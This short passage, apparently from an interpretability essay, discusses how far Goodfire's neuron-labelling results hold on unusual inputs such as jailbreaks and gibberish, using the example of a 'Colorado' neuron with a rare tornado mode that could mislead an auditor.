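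We don't yet know how far the new results extend to unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on, and proposes tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns a model has to learn within the prompt. Goodfire's own paper describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Such a mode hardly affects an average over ordinary text, but an auditor relying on the label "Colorado" would misread the neuron whenever the tornado mode was active.
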